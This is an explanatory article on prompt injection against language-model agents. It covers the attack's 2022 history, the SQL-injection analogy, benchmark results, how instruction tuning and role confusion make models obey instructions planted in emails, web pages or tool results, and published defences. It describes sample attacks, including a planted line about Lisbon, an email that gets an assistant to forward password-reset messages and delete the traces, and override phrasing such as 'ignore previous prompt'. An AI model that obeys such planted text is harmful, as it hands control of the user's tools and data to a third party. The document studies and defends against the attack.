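# Prompt injection: why language models trained to follow instructions also follow instructions hidden in data

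## What prompt injection is and how a language model reads a prompt

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, a program that continues text by predicting what comes next. The attacker puts an instruction into text that the model is given to work on, such as an email or a web page. The model then carries out the instruction, although neither the user nor the developer wanted it to. The name dates from 2022, and the weakness has still not been fixed.

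In a harmless example, Dana asks her email assistant to summarise a message from a supplier. The message says that parts due on Monday will arrive on Thursday, and its last line is an instruction to end any summary with the sentence "Lisbon is lovely in spring." If Dana's summary ends with that sentence, the injection has worked. Neither Dana nor the developer asked for the remark, so the supplier, or whoever else got the line into the email, has decided part of what her software does.

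### One sequence of tokens

A language model does not receive Dana's request and the supplier's email as two separate objects. Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer cuts all the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with a number. The model takes in the resulting list, up to a maximum length that developers call the context window, and computes a probability for every token that could come next:

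$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

The surrounding software picks a token from those probabilities, appends it to the list and runs the model again. This loop produces Dana's summary one token at a time. Any earlier token can affect the next one, and the formula has no separate input for instructions.

Developers add labels to the list to record who wrote what. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a set of formatting rules called the chat template turns the whole conversation into a single stream. Special tokens, which are reserved symbols that only the template can insert, mark where each message starts and stops. An ordinary word right after the opening token gives the message's role: "system" for the developer, "user" for the user, "assistant" for the model's own output, and "tool"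 for whatever a tool returned. Some models also have a label for their own reasoning.

In Dana's case, the list of tokens starts with a special token that opens a message, followed by the word "system" and the developer's text, which says that this is an email assistant and describes the tools it can use. A special token closes that message, and another opens the next, which is labeled "user" and contains Dana's request. The message after that is labeled "assistant" and contains a call to the tool that fetches email. The next is labeled "tool" and contains the supplier's entire email, including the greeting, the delivery date and the line about Lisbon. The list ends just after a special token opens another "assistant" message, and the text the model produces from there is the summary.

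The supplier cannot forge the real markers. If he types the characters that engineers use to write a special token, the tokenizer turns them into several ordinary tokens, never the reserved one. The list therefore correctly records where the Lisbon line came from, because the role word after the nearest preceding special token is "tool". Edelman and colleagues note that a network of only two layers could perform this lookup. But training isn't guaranteed to produce a model that does so, and even a model that does need not act on the result.

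Because the assistant fetched the email itself, it is an agent, meaning a language model that calls tools and reads their results. The model itself only produces text. When that text has the form of a tool call, the software around the model runs the call, appends the output to the context as a tool message and runs the model again. A task may take many such rounds, and each can add text written by strangers to the context.

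The harm an injected instruction can do depends largely on what other tools the model can use. *Prompt injection* (2025), a series of posts on software developer Simon Willison's weblog, includes a 2023 talk about an assistant that can search, send and delete email. An attacker emails the assistant's owner a message containing instructions to find password-reset emails, forward them to the attacker and delete the traces. The attack works the same way as in the Lisbon case, except that the model has a tool for sending email.

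### Who the attacker is

The Lisbon line is an indirect prompt injection because a third party plants the instruction in content that the model retrieves. In a direct prompt injection, the person using the application types the instruction. Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, collected early examples from a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup released in September 2022. The bot used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to reply to any tweet that mentioned remote work. People soon tweeted instructions at the bot, and it followed them. One tweet got it to reveal its original instructions.

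Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, for example to get information that the model should refuse to give. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. Usage is still loose. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a post by the vendor Pillar Security, reports that OWASP's and MITRE's standard catalogues of AI threats both file jailbreaking under prompt injection.

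The distinction matters because the two attacks exploit different failures. No developer has a rule against mentioning Lisbon, and the assistant should have written the sentence if Dana had asked for it, so the only problem with the instruction is who gave it. An attacker can also combine the two attacks by planting a request in an email that the model should refuse from anyone.

Studies of indirect injection usually assume that the attacker can write text that will end up in a tool message, but cannot edit the system message or the user's request, or produce real special tokens. He normally cannot see the conversation either. For example, the supplier does not know what Dana will ask for, which model her assistant uses or what other tools it has.

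Knowing the names of the user and the model helps an attacker only slightly. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a generic injection on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and varied what the attacker knew. The injection achieved its goal in 45.8% of test cases when it included no names, and in 47.7% when it addressed both the user and the model correctly. A wrong guess at either name roughly halved the success rate, to about 23%, so on these numbers an attacker who doesn't know the names does better to leave them out than to guess.

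Some researchers give the attacker more control. Edelman and colleagues let their attacker insert any characters into a tool result, whereas a real tool might strip or escape some of them. They say that this assumption is more permissive, and it means their success rates can't be compared directly with those from stricter set-ups.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described a range of attackers' goals in an October 2025 statement that Willison quotes. At the mild end, an attacker biases an agent's opinion while it shops for the user. At the severe end, the attacker gets the agent to fetch and leak private data or credentials. The mild attack needs no suspicious tool call. A hotel listing that contains an instruction to recommend that hotel changes only the agent's answer, as the Lisbon line does.

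### The events of 2022

The earliest dated report comes from Preamble, an AI security company. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble wrote privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 about injections that disrupted classification tasks on GPT-3, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble published the report on 22 September. Its researcher Jon Cefalu then claimed credit for the discovery in a comment under Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022).

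By then the attack had a name. On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, and had called it a prompt-injection attack, but few people seem to have noticed. On 11 September Riley Goodside posted demonstrations in which GPT-3 was told to translate a text into French and instead obeyed an instruction inside the text. The attack still worked after he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, apparently unaware of the May tweet, and has since credited @himbodhisattva with coining it.

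Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro of AE Studio soon studied such attacks on GPT-3 in *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022). More capable models turned out to be easier to attack, and because GPT-3's output varied from run to run, an attacker could keep trying. In these early demonstrations, attackers mostly typed the instruction in themselves. *Not What You've Signed Up For*, by Kai Greshake and colleagues (2023), described the indirect form, in which the instruction is placed in content that an application will retrieve.

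### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. SQL injection is an old attack on programs that do this carelessly, such as a website that looks up a user by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a query. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the quotation mark ends the username early, and the database runs the rest as a command.

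The standard cure is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the query with a gap in it:

`select * from users where username = ?`

and hands over the username separately. The database treats the username only as a value to compare with other values. It may contain a complete and valid SQL command, and the command still does nothing, because the gap can hold data and nothing else.

In 2022, Willison hoped language models could do the same, with one parameter for the instructions and another for the data. A correspondent pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" separately, and that injections in the input still worked. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

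Chat templates have since provided half of what he asked for by keeping the supplier's email inside a boundary that the supplier cannot break. Language models still lack the other half, a step found in databases that applies fixed rules so that nothing inside the boundary is treated as an instruction.

It would also be hard to define "inert" for an email. A database never has to interpret a username, but the assistant has to interpret the supplier's message to summarise it. Some legitimate requests depend on directions in the data. In one of Debenedetti and colleagues' test tasks, an agent is asked to pay the bill in a certain file, and the payee and amount appear only in that file.

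In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against relying on the comparison with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that security professionals with a background in web applications tend to assume that the two attacks are alike and have similar fixes. He argues that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions, and that there is only ever a "next token". In his view, training a model to rank instructions above data, or marking the data for it, adds the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

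"No distinction" is a slight overstatement, since role labels do mark the distinction in the input. But he is right on the point that matters for the comparison, which is that the database enforces the separation, while the model has at best learned to follow it.

David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. The supplier, for example, has no access to Dana's mailbox, but he can write to her assistant, which does. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he argues that a language model stays confusable, so developers should limit what it can do once confused, using ordinary code that does not depend on the model's judgement. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He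 fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, when many websites already used SQL and few had protected themselves.

### How researchers measure it

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The phrase hides a choice of denominator. A rate per attempt can look small while the risk is large. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

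$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 63%. This is why Willison says that 99% is a failing grade in application security.

Many of the published rates come from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four workplaces, with mailboxes, bank accounts and so on that an agent can read and change through tools. A user task is an ordinary request, such as summarising the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The benchmark plants the injection where a stranger's text could plausibly appear, in an email body or on a web page, for instance. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same workplace gives the security cases:

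| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The set has grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Researchers still run current models on it, including 13 from six providers in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026).

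AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Fixed code computes all three by comparing the mailbox or bank account before and after the run and checking the agent's output. AgentDojo does not use a second language model as judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

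A low success rate on this benchmark does not always indicate resistance. In the 2024 tests, weaker models were often harder to attack, plausibly because they tried but could not complete the attacker's task. A model may also refuse a task because of its content, whoever asks. Edelman and colleagues therefore measured how often each model did the attacker's tasks when the user requested them directly. Under their permissive set-up, Claude Opus 5 complied with 28.6% of these requests when they came from the user and 29.7% when they came from an injection. The similar rates suggest that the model gave the user's instructions no more weight than injected ones, even though the 29.7% alone would suggest that it usually resists injections.

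The result also depends on how hard the attacker tried. A static attack is fixed in advance without regard to the defence being tested, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that defence. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks, because it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any one known attack and little else. One defence they tried repeats the user's request after every tool result, so that it is always the most recent instruction in the context. This worked reasonably well against their fixed injection, but they doubted that it would last, since an attacker who knew about the repetition could also instruct the model to ignore later instructions. The success rate of a static attack is only a lower bound on what a defence lets through.

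## Why training models to follow instructions makes them follow instructions in data

Developers train a model like the one behind Dana's assistant first to predict text, then to answer requests, and then to give answers that score well with people or automatic checks. Each stage rewards something slightly different from doing what Dana asks. Unless developers add examples that teach the model to ignore instructions from other sources, a model that obeys any instruction it reads, including one in a supplier's email, can do as well in training as one that obeys only Dana.

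### From predicting text to answering requests

The first stage, pretraining, runs the model over a huge collection of text, typically from the internet. At every position the model gives a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the loss:

$$L_{\text{pretraining}} = -\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Pretraining rewards a model only for assigning high probability to the token that comes next in its training text. That text has no fixed speaker. A forum page may have a dozen authors, characters in a novel give each other orders, and an exam paper lists instructions with the answers somewhere else. To predict such text well, the model must learn that compliance often follows a request, but that a refusal or more requests may follow instead. Pretraining does not teach the model whose requests to answer,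 since there is no user yet.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is awkward to use. According to *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026), base models such as GPT-3 can solve a new task from a few examples in the prompt, but can't follow arbitrary instructions without examples. A base model that reads "Summarise this email" may continue with another exercise of the same kind, because the line could easily come from a worksheet.

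In instruction tuning, developers collect requests, pair each one with a good response, and train the model further on the pairs. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) describes two early versions of this method. T0 and FLAN were trained on a fixed set of well-defined tasks and tested on new ones. InstructGPT, Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on varied instructions with no clear boundaries between tasks and tested on the kinds of requests users make. Today's chat assistants are trained more like InstructGPT.

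The loss is nearly the same as before, with one extra factor:

$$L_{\text{tuning}} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if token } t \text{ belongs to the response} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The factor $m_t$ is a mask that limits the loss to response tokens. The model still reads the system message, the user's request and any attached email, and all of them affect its predictions, but it isn't penalized for predicting those parts badly. Developers want a model that answers Dana's requests and have little use for one that predicts them. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) use a loss of this form to fine-tune their own models in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*.

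With the mask in place, the loss has no term for predicting the email, so the email affects training only through the response that follows it. A model can therefore learn that a line in an email has no authority only from examples in which the line would have changed the response but the target response shows no trace of it. Removing the mask wouldn't help much, since the model would then also be trained to write suppliers' emails.

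In the last stage, the model writes its own responses and training pushes it towards those with high scores. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, tested models from two early forms of this. For its FeedME models, OpenAI fine-tuned on model-written samples that human raters had scored highly. For its models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Anthropic used a second model that predicts human preferences, and trained the language model to maximise the predicted score. Either way, the aim is roughly to raise the average reward $r$ over a set of prompts $D$:

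$$\max_{P} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x, y) \right]$$

Here $x$ is everything in the context and $y$ is the response. The response is scored as a whole, and only on prompts that the developers thought to include. If none of those prompts contains an instruction from a third party, the reward adds nothing to what instruction tuning taught the model about whose instructions to follow. If some do, the outcome depends on whether the scorer detects that the response followed the instruction. A rater who reads a correct summary with a remark about Lisbon at the end could easily let it pass. An agent rewarded when a program finds the task complete can also follow such an instruction without losing reward, unless the program checks for actions outside the task.

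### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a thousand examples with emails and web pages attached, and only the user's messages contain instructions. The rules "follow every instruction in the context" and "follow the user's instructions" would both fit all the target responses.

| Example | Output under "do whatever the context asks" | Output under "do what the user asks" | Target response |
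|---|---|---|---|
| User wants a summary; the email gives a delivery date | Summary | Summary | Summary |
| User wants a translation; the page describes a hotel | Translation | Translation | Translation |
| User wants a summary; the email also asks for a sentence about Lisbon | Summary and the Lisbon sentence | Summary | Summary |

The training set has only examples like the top two rows. On those examples, a model gives each response the same probability whichever rule it has learned, so the loss is the same. For example, if each target response has probability 0.5, the average loss per example is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$ under both rules. Adding any number of examples of the same kind would leave the losses equal.

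If we add ten examples like the bottom row, in which the two rules conflict, a model that does what the user asks still gives each target a probability of 0.5, so its average loss stays at 0.693. A model that follows any instruction in the context predicts the Lisbon sentence and gives the plain summary a probability of, say, 0.001. Its loss on each of the ten examples is 6.91, which raises its average over all 1,010 to 0.755. Training now favours "do what the user asks" solely because of these ten examples, which make up 1% of the data.

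Without the conflict cases, which rule a model learns depends on which is easier to learn. "Do whatever the context asks" is plausibly the easier one, since a model can apply it without tracking where each sentence came from. Real training data may also favor that rule. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the lack of separation partly to developers building chat models to take instructions anywhere in the input, from the system prompt or from the user. Users also sometimes want a model to carry out the steps in a document, which gives the model practice at obeying text that the user didn't write.

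Adding training examples in which a planted instruction conflicts with the user's isn't quite enough either, because the model can learn an unintended rule from them. If every planted instruction looks like an attack, "ignore anything that looks like an attack" fits the examples as well as "do what the user asks", and a model that learns the first rule will still follow a planted instruction that politely requests a sentence about Lisbon. *StruQ* (2024), a proposal for training models against injections, avoids this by drawing planted and genuine instructions from the same pool. The model then can't tell them apart by their wording and has to go by where they appear.

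Position is another accidental cue. If most training prompts end with the request, a model can also fit them by learning to do the last thing asked. In tests by Yi and colleagues, injections worked best at the end of the external text, and they suspect this is because most instructions in the training data also came at the end.

### Early tests on more and less capable models

If training taught models to follow any instruction in their context, models that are better at following instructions should be easier to hijack. Three studies from 2023 provide evidence on this, and their results don't quite agree.

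McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. One of the eleven winners, out of 99 submissions, was a prompt injection task with 1,000 examples. Each prompt begins with an instruction to repeat or capitalise sentences without following any instructions in them, followed by a few worked examples and then a sentence that contains a command. The correct response repeats or capitalises that sentence. The score is the model's loss on this response, which is high when the model assigns it a low probability.

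The smallest models had a high loss because they couldn't do the copying task. The loss fell as pretraining increased to about $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, by which point models could follow the pattern of the examples. Beyond that, it rose again in every series of models, which McKenzie and colleagues interpret as the point where models start to follow the planted command. But the loss can also rise because a model has become more confident in a wrong answer it was already giving, so the curve doesn't show how often models obeyed the command.

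Yi and colleagues' benchmark, BIPIA, measures how often models follow instructions planted in emails, web pages, tables, code and news articles while answering questions about the first four or summarizing the last. It has 250 attacker instructions, half of them for testing. Yi and colleagues planted the test instructions at the start, middle or end of the text to make 86,250 test prompts. Across 25 models, the attacks succeeded on an average of 11.8% of the prompts. They succeeded most often on the two strongest models, GPT-4 (31.0%) and GPT-3.5-turbo (26.2%). Yi and colleagues measured capability by Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models. The correlation between rating and attack success was 0.64 over all tasks and 0.66 on the text tasks, but about zero on code.

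A correlation of 0.64 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and some models fall far from the trend. WizardLM-70B had the third-highest rating of the 25 models but an attack success rate of only 8.0%, while OpenAssistant-Pythia-12B had one of the lowest ratings and a success rate of 15.5%. Summarisation was easier to attack than the other text tasks, possibly because its prompt template has no user request after the external text. That would again fit the idea that models do the last thing asked.

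Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, got a different ranking. They gave eight instruction-tuned models a question and some search results that contained the answer, and planted a second question in the results. They used 1,000 items from each of four question-answering datasets. One of their measures is the share of its accuracy that a model loses because of the planted question. The other, the instruction discrimination rate (IDR), compares how often the model answers the user's question correctly with how often it answers the planted one correctly:

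$$\text{IDR} = \frac{\text{accuracy on the user's question}}{\text{accuracy on the user's question} + \text{accuracy on the planted question}}$$

GPT-3.5-turbo was among the most vulnerable models on BIPIA, but here it was one of the two most robust, together with Claude 2. Skill at following instructions didn't predict robustness among the open models. Zephyr-7B had a win rate of 90.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, but was the weakest of the eight models against injections. LLaMA2-70B-Chat scored even higher, 92.7%, and was no more robust than some much smaller models. Three students labelled the models' responses to 100 of the questions by hand and found much the same order of robustness.

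Differences in set-up probably explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues put a warning in the system prompt to ignore instructions in the search results, while Yi and colleagues used such warnings only in their defences. A model that follows instructions well also follows the warning well. When Li and colleagues then added a phrase to the injection telling the model to disregard what came before, robustness fell most in the three models that had been most robust and hardly changed in the least robust ones. So better instruction following seems to help either the developer or the attacker, depending on whose instruction is more effective.

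### Whether later models keep the pattern

Early results gave reason not to extrapolate from such curves. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the contest's eleven tasks recovered in large enough models. Performance on the prompt injection task had followed the opposite shape, first improving and then getting worse, but nobody knew what would happen in still larger models.

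The pattern has mostly not lasted. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a competition in which people attacked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The success rate per attempt had a correlation of −0.31 with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. This is the opposite sign from BIPIA, but with so few models it could easily be chance ($p = 0.3$). Among the Claude 4.5 models, the more capable ones were harder to attack: 1.3% of attempts succeeded on Haiku, 1.0% on Sonnet and 0.5% on Opus. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, and 8.5% of attempts succeeded on Gemini compared with 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its raw capability.

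*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on injections from real web pages. Small models were the easiest to hijack, at a rate of 4.2%, compared with 1.2% for large models and 0.6% for both medium-sized and closed-source ones. A model doesn't have to be huge to resist injections. In *RAISED* (2026), the open model Qwen3.8-27B had low attack success rates on AgentDojo without any added defence.

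*When the Manual Lies* (2026), a recent benchmark, still finds more capable models more vulnerable. The attacker hides the instruction in a tool's description, and the five most capable models carried it out in over 89% of cases. Some smaller models didn't, but only because they couldn't manage the steps. However, the model with a rate of nearly 100%, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and a tool description is an odd place to test whether models obey instructions in data, since a model has to follow the description to use the tool.

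Models remain vulnerable to injection. In *INFUSE* (2026), which covers 19 models, injections compromised an average of 19.6% of runs when a language model judged the results, and 15.4% when a fixed rule did. But capability and susceptibility no longer seem to be linked. The most likely reason is that developers now train their models on conflict cases, and a capable model can learn "do what the user asks" from those cases just as it learned to follow instructions. This would also explain the wide differences between developers.

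### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

An attack success rate mixes up several things, including whether the model was able to do what the attacker wanted and whether it refused because the request looked harmful. Zverev and colleagues wanted to measure only whether a model treats a piece of text differently when it arrives as data. They describe a model as a function $g$ with two inputs, an instruction and some data, which returns a probability distribution over outputs. Then they take a task prompt $s$, some data $d$ and a short extra request $x$, called the probe, and put the probe in one input or the other:

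$$\text{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x) \sim p}\; \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\, x+d),\; g(s+x,\, d)\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ measures how different two distributions are, and $p$ is the distribution of test cases. A model that simply concatenates its two inputs behaves the same way whichever input contains the probe, so it scores zero. A model that never executes anything in the data input should score high, because it answers the probe when it is in the instruction input and only processes it when it is in the data input.

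Nobody can compute this directly, since a model has far too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore choose probes with a one-word answer that is very unlikely to turn up unless the model answers the probe. In their example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a remark about a failed product launch, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the probe. They call such a word a witness, $w$. Writing $y^I$ for the output with the probe in the instruction and $y^D$ for the output with the probe in the data, the practical scores are

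$$\widehat{\text{sep}} = \frac{\#\{\, w \in y^I \text{ and } w \notin y^D \,\}}{\#\{\, w \in y^I \,\}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{uti}} = \frac{\#\{\, w \in y^I \,\}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of test cases. Separation is the share of probes that the model leaves alone in the data, out of those it answers when they are in the instruction. Utility here means only the share of probes that it answers when it should.

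Their dataset, SEP (for "Should it be Executed or Processed?"), has 9,160 cases. They wrote 30 general tasks by hand, had GPT-4 expand them into 300 subtasks with accompanying texts, and combined these with 100 handwritten probes. None of the nine models they tested has a separate input for data, so they put the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. They also tried several prompts that told the model which part was data. In the table, "best prompt" is the one that worked best on a separate validation set. All values are percentages.

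| Model | Separation: default | Separation: best prompt | Separation: fine-tuned | Utility: default | Utility: best prompt | Utility: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | – | 83.3 | 96.6 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 | 89.5 | – | 79.2 | 83.2 | – |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 56.9 | 56.9 | 96.4 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 64.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 | 30.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 69.2 |
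| Llama-3 8B | 30.8 | 49.8 | 98.4 | 86.0 | 74.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 44.3 | 62.6 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 59.7 | 16.5 |
| Starling 7B | 14.0 | 39.5 | 95.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 | 77.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 30.0 | 36.3 | 96.1 | 50.4 | 63.1 | 40.7 |

The default scores are low, and more capable models within a family tend to score lower. For example, GPT-4 was much worse than GPT-3.5 at separating instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at doing two things at once, so they classify the remark and also name the crows. They conjecture that scaling up is unlikely to fix the problem.

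The test behind these default scores is harsher than it looks, as Zverev and colleagues partly acknowledge. The probe sits in the user's message, and developers train chat models to answer users. A model that had perfectly learned to do what the user asks would answer the question about crows and score zero. The scores with the best prompt are a fairer measure, because that prompt states that the user's text is only data. With it, GPT-4 scored 95.3%, though it had also helped to write the dataset, and it still answered hundreds of probes that it should have treated as data.

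For the seven open models, the best prompt raised average separation from 37.5% to 52.6%, while utility fell from 67.8% to 62.3%. Adding up to 20 tokens chosen by a computer search to increase separation raised it by only about 7 points. Fine-tuning brought average separation to about 96% but cut utility to 50%. For the version in the table, Zverev and colleagues trained the models to prefer an output that ignores the probe over one that answers it. Two other fine-tuning methods reduced utility by about as much.

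Llama-2 is the worst case. After fine-tuning, it answered only 16.5% of the probes in the instruction, though it was supposed to answer all of them, and its separation score of 93.3% is calculated only from that 16.5%. It may have learned to ignore stray questions wherever they appear, which is another unintended rule that fits the examples. Zverev and colleagues expect new approaches, such as different training procedures or a change of architecture, to help with finding a real solution. *ASIDE* (2025) later proposed a change of architecture, and it uses their dataset and score.

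### How much instruction tuning adds

Almost all of these experiments compare one tuned model with another, so they can't show how much of the weakness comes from tuning. Base models are also influenced by text in the context, which is how they solve a task from a few examples, and an injected sentence can influence them in the same way. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which publishes experiments from 2022, reports that attempts to hijack GPT-2, a model without instruction tuning, succeeded 7.9% of the time. The rate for GPT-3 Davinci was 24.3%, but Davinci has over a hundred times as many parameters, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of training method.

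The closest thing to a direct comparison is the contest data from McKenzie and colleagues, who ran the prompt injection task on base models and on tuned models from the same developers. At large scale, the tuned series, GPT-3 FeedME and Anthropic's RLHF models, had the highest losses, which fits the idea that tuning makes the problem worse. But loss also rose with scale in the series that had only been pretrained, so tuning can't be the whole cause. Anthropic's results are also harder to interpret because its models were tuned on dialogue and the test prompts weren't in dialogue form.

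*Jatmo*, a defence by Piet and Alrashed (2023), rests on the stronger claim that models can follow instructions only after instruction tuning. An instruction-tuned "teacher" model does one task, such as summarising, on a set of inputs. The developer then fine-tunes a base model on those inputs and the teacher's outputs, without the prompt that described the task. The best attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of cases against the resulting models, and in over 90% against GPT-3.5-Turbo.

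GPT-3.5-Turbo differs from a Jatmo model in more than its tuning. It takes its task from the prompt, which an injection can try to override, whereas a Jatmo model has its one task built in. The gap between them was also smaller in a later test. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) used a different set of attacks, which succeeded every time against GPT-3.5 Turbo and roughly 10% to 25% of the time against Jatmo models. The models that did their task better were also easier to hijack.

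*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) casts doubt on the premise that models learn to follow instructions from instruction tuning. Fine-tuning a base model on one narrow task, such as writing poems or solving maths problems, can make it follow instructions in general. Training it on good responses without the requests has a similar effect. This suggests that a base model is already close to following instructions after pretraining, and that instruction tuning mostly makes it do so reliably. The same would then hold for injected instructions, which a base model follows occasionally and a tuned model follows often, unless its training included examples of conflicting instructions.

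A cleaner test would give the same tasks and injections to one current model before and after instruction tuning, and count how often each version does what the attacker wants. None of these studies does this. It would be hard to do fairly, because a base model will often fail to produce Dana's summary at all, and a low attack success rate would then be very weak evidence that it can tell her request from the supplier's.

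## How a model works out who is speaking

To do only what Dana asks, her assistant has to identify which text is hers. The role word at the start of each message, right after the special token, gives the true source, but language models don't rely on it alone. They also use the text's style, where it appears in the context, and whether something nearby looks like a message marker. An attacker can partly control all of these.

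Researchers call it role confusion when a model internally treats text as coming from the wrong role. Role spoofing is an attack that causes role confusion, typically by making part of a tool result look like a message from the user.

### Three rules that agree on ordinary conversations

Edelman and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to look up the true role by constructing a network that does it. The network is a transformer, the type behind nearly all current language models, and each layer has one attention head, which lets a token take in information from earlier tokens. In the first layer, each token takes in information from the token just before it, so a role word such as "tool" gets marked if it follows the special token that opens a message. In the second layer, the head finds the latest marked role word and copies its role. With suitable weights, this network gets the role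 right in every conversation up to a chosen maximum length, whatever an attacker writes in a tool result.

With other weights, the same network goes by content. If $D_{\text{user}}(x)$ is the probability of the word $x$ in user messages and $D_{\text{tool}}(x)$ its probability in tool results, each word has the score

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{D_{\text{user}}(x)}{D_{\text{tool}}(x)}$$

The network averages the scores of words near the end of a message and classifies the message as the user's if the average is positive. For example, if "please" were four times as common in user messages as in tool results, its score would be $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, while a word equally common in both would score 0.

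The network can also look for role words after message markers but accept ordinary text that merely resembles a marker. One weight, $\eta$, sets how much these imitations count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as real ones). Edelman and colleagues work out what each rule does with an ordinary conversation and with three kinds of attack:

| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading wording | Imitation markers | Both |
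|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the wording | Right | Fooled | Right | Fooled |
| Go by the latest role word after any marker, real or imitation | Right | Right | Fooled | Fooled |
| Go by the latest role word after a real marker | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The entries for wording hold only with high probability, since a message can contain untypical words by chance.

Ordinary conversations can't separate these rules, just as ordinary training examples can't separate "do whatever the context asks" from "do what the user asks". If a conversation has no imitation markers, changing $\eta$ changes nothing inside the network, so the training loss is exactly the same at every value. Pretraining may even favour a high $\eta$, because transcripts on the web mark their speakers in plain text. The proof doesn't show which weights training will find.

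### Reading roles from a model's activations

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to measure which role a model assigns to each piece of text. They used probes, which in this case are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, the internal values it computes for each token. (Zverev and colleagues used the same word for their test questions.)

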